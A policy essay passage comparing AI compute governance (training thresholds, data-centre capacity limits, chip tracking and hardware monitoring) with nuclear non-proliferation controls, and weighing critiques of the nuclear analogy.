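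Monitoring hardware does not reveal what a training run is for. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for checking large training runs by monitoring compute, notes that the same hardware can train a beneficial model or one for criminal use, and that the two runs differ at most in their code and data. It compares this with centrifuges, which can make reactor fuel or weapon material depending on how operators arrange them and how long they run. The comparison is fair, but an inspector can find out which material an enrichment plant is making by sampling the product, while tests of a model may miss some of its abilities.

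Governments could count chips instead of operations. The revoked American executive order did this with a second threshold, which required reports on any data centre with fast internal networking and a theoretical capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Running at full speed, such a centre would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in just under 12 days. A limit on capacity is similar to a limit on the number of centrifuges, and inspectors can check either by visiting.

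Developers could also avoid a capacity limit on single data centres by splitting a training run over several sites that each stay below it. Harned points to research on this kind of distributed training. California's vetoed bill used the same capacity figure but did not require a single data centre to reach it. Barnett suggests other responses, such as limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that distributed training produces, though he admits that a skilled developer might disguise this traffic.

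Several proposals would build the checks into the hardware. Chips could be designed to work only if they reported their location, and monitoring devices could distinguish training from the ordinary use of a finished model. These would be the nearest equivalent to the IAEA's seals and cameras. Barnett says the devices must advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by governments. If rival states did not trust the devices, the last resort would be to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they had no power, but then nobody could use the chips.

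Smuggled chips are also harder to detect at ports than smuggled uranium because, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes, they are not radioactive. Large data centres are easier to find because they show up in satellite images and power companies' records. Military sites are the hardest to inspect, since a government may refuse inspectors even if it has nothing to hide. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite distrusting each other. Barnett cites this as a precedent, though he thinks today's leaders are unlikely to agree to anything similar unless they fear an AI race more than the inspections.

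### What chips and centrifuges share

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that AI training resembles uranium enrichment because both depend on an input that is hard to produce and that governments could regulate. It shows a 960-megawatt data-centre campus next to the nuclear power station that supplies it, and says both can be detected and monitored. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* draws the same parallel but calls it inexact. Chips do the processing, and data is what they process. Strictly, chips therefore correspond to centrifuges, and training compute corresponds to separative work, a measure of enrichment effort.

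The supply of chips is at least as easy to monitor as that of nuclear equipment. A few factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Barnett expects governments to find it much easier to track new chips as they leave the factory than to find those already sold. Training a leading model is expensive and takes months of planning, so a regulator can know about it beforehand, much as a fuel order specifies the enrichment level before anyone makes the fuel.

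These similarities hold for the largest models, but they would weaken if the compute needed for a dangerous ability kept falling. One Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a year performs about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. For that chip to train a model in a year with an ability that now takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, efficiency would have to improve 10,000-fold. That would take about 8.4 years if efficiency tripled every year, or 5.1 years if it grew sixfold every year. Findings by Gundlach and colleagues make progress this fast less likely for a single chip, because they suggest that small training runs have benefited much less from past progress than large ones. Barnett accepts that compute-based regulation would probably be infeasible if one consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model. The uranium rules don't face this problem, because no advance in technique will let someone make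 a bomb from a few grams.

### The argument over the nuclear analogy

Some of the most ambitious proposals for AI rely on the nuclear comparison. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states could agree to keep dangerous AI from rogue actors, as they agreed to keep fissile material from terrorists. It proposes controls to ensure that chips reach only legitimate users. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI because they combine legal duties with inspection.

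*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and summarises criticisms of the analogy. Several critics, including Kaushik, Klyman and Piliero, object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Stewart adds that AI is digital and difficult to detect. Boudreaux and colleagues note that people disagree about how dangerous AI is, and Sepasspour notes that its development is fast and uncertain.

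Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even without a close resemblance. It gives people a vocabulary for describing rivalry between states and makes far-reaching proposals respectable enough to discuss. It can also show which policies would fail for AI, which she counts as a lesson too. Her sample consists of works that already drew on nuclear history, so it is weak evidence of how many scholars find the analogy helpful.

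Her defence is convincing for the purposes she lists, but those don't include setting a threshold. She accepts that directly transferring a policy would require close similarity, and copying the structure of the uranium rules would be a direct transfer. The general-purpose objection is weaker against thresholds than against the analogy as a whole. Uranium and industrial chemicals also have many peaceful uses, and regulators have relied on numbers partly to leave most of those uses alone. Stewart's point about detection is a stronger objection, because a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell who has crossed it.

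The political history is a further reason for caution. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology under the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. In their account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers could destroy each other and shared an interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* cites Stewart, who describes nuclear governance as a patchwork that grew over decades in response to crises. Governments could build it that slowly because the properties of uranium do not change. The compute needed for a given AI ability, by contrast, would fall by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years if efficiency kept tripling every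 year.
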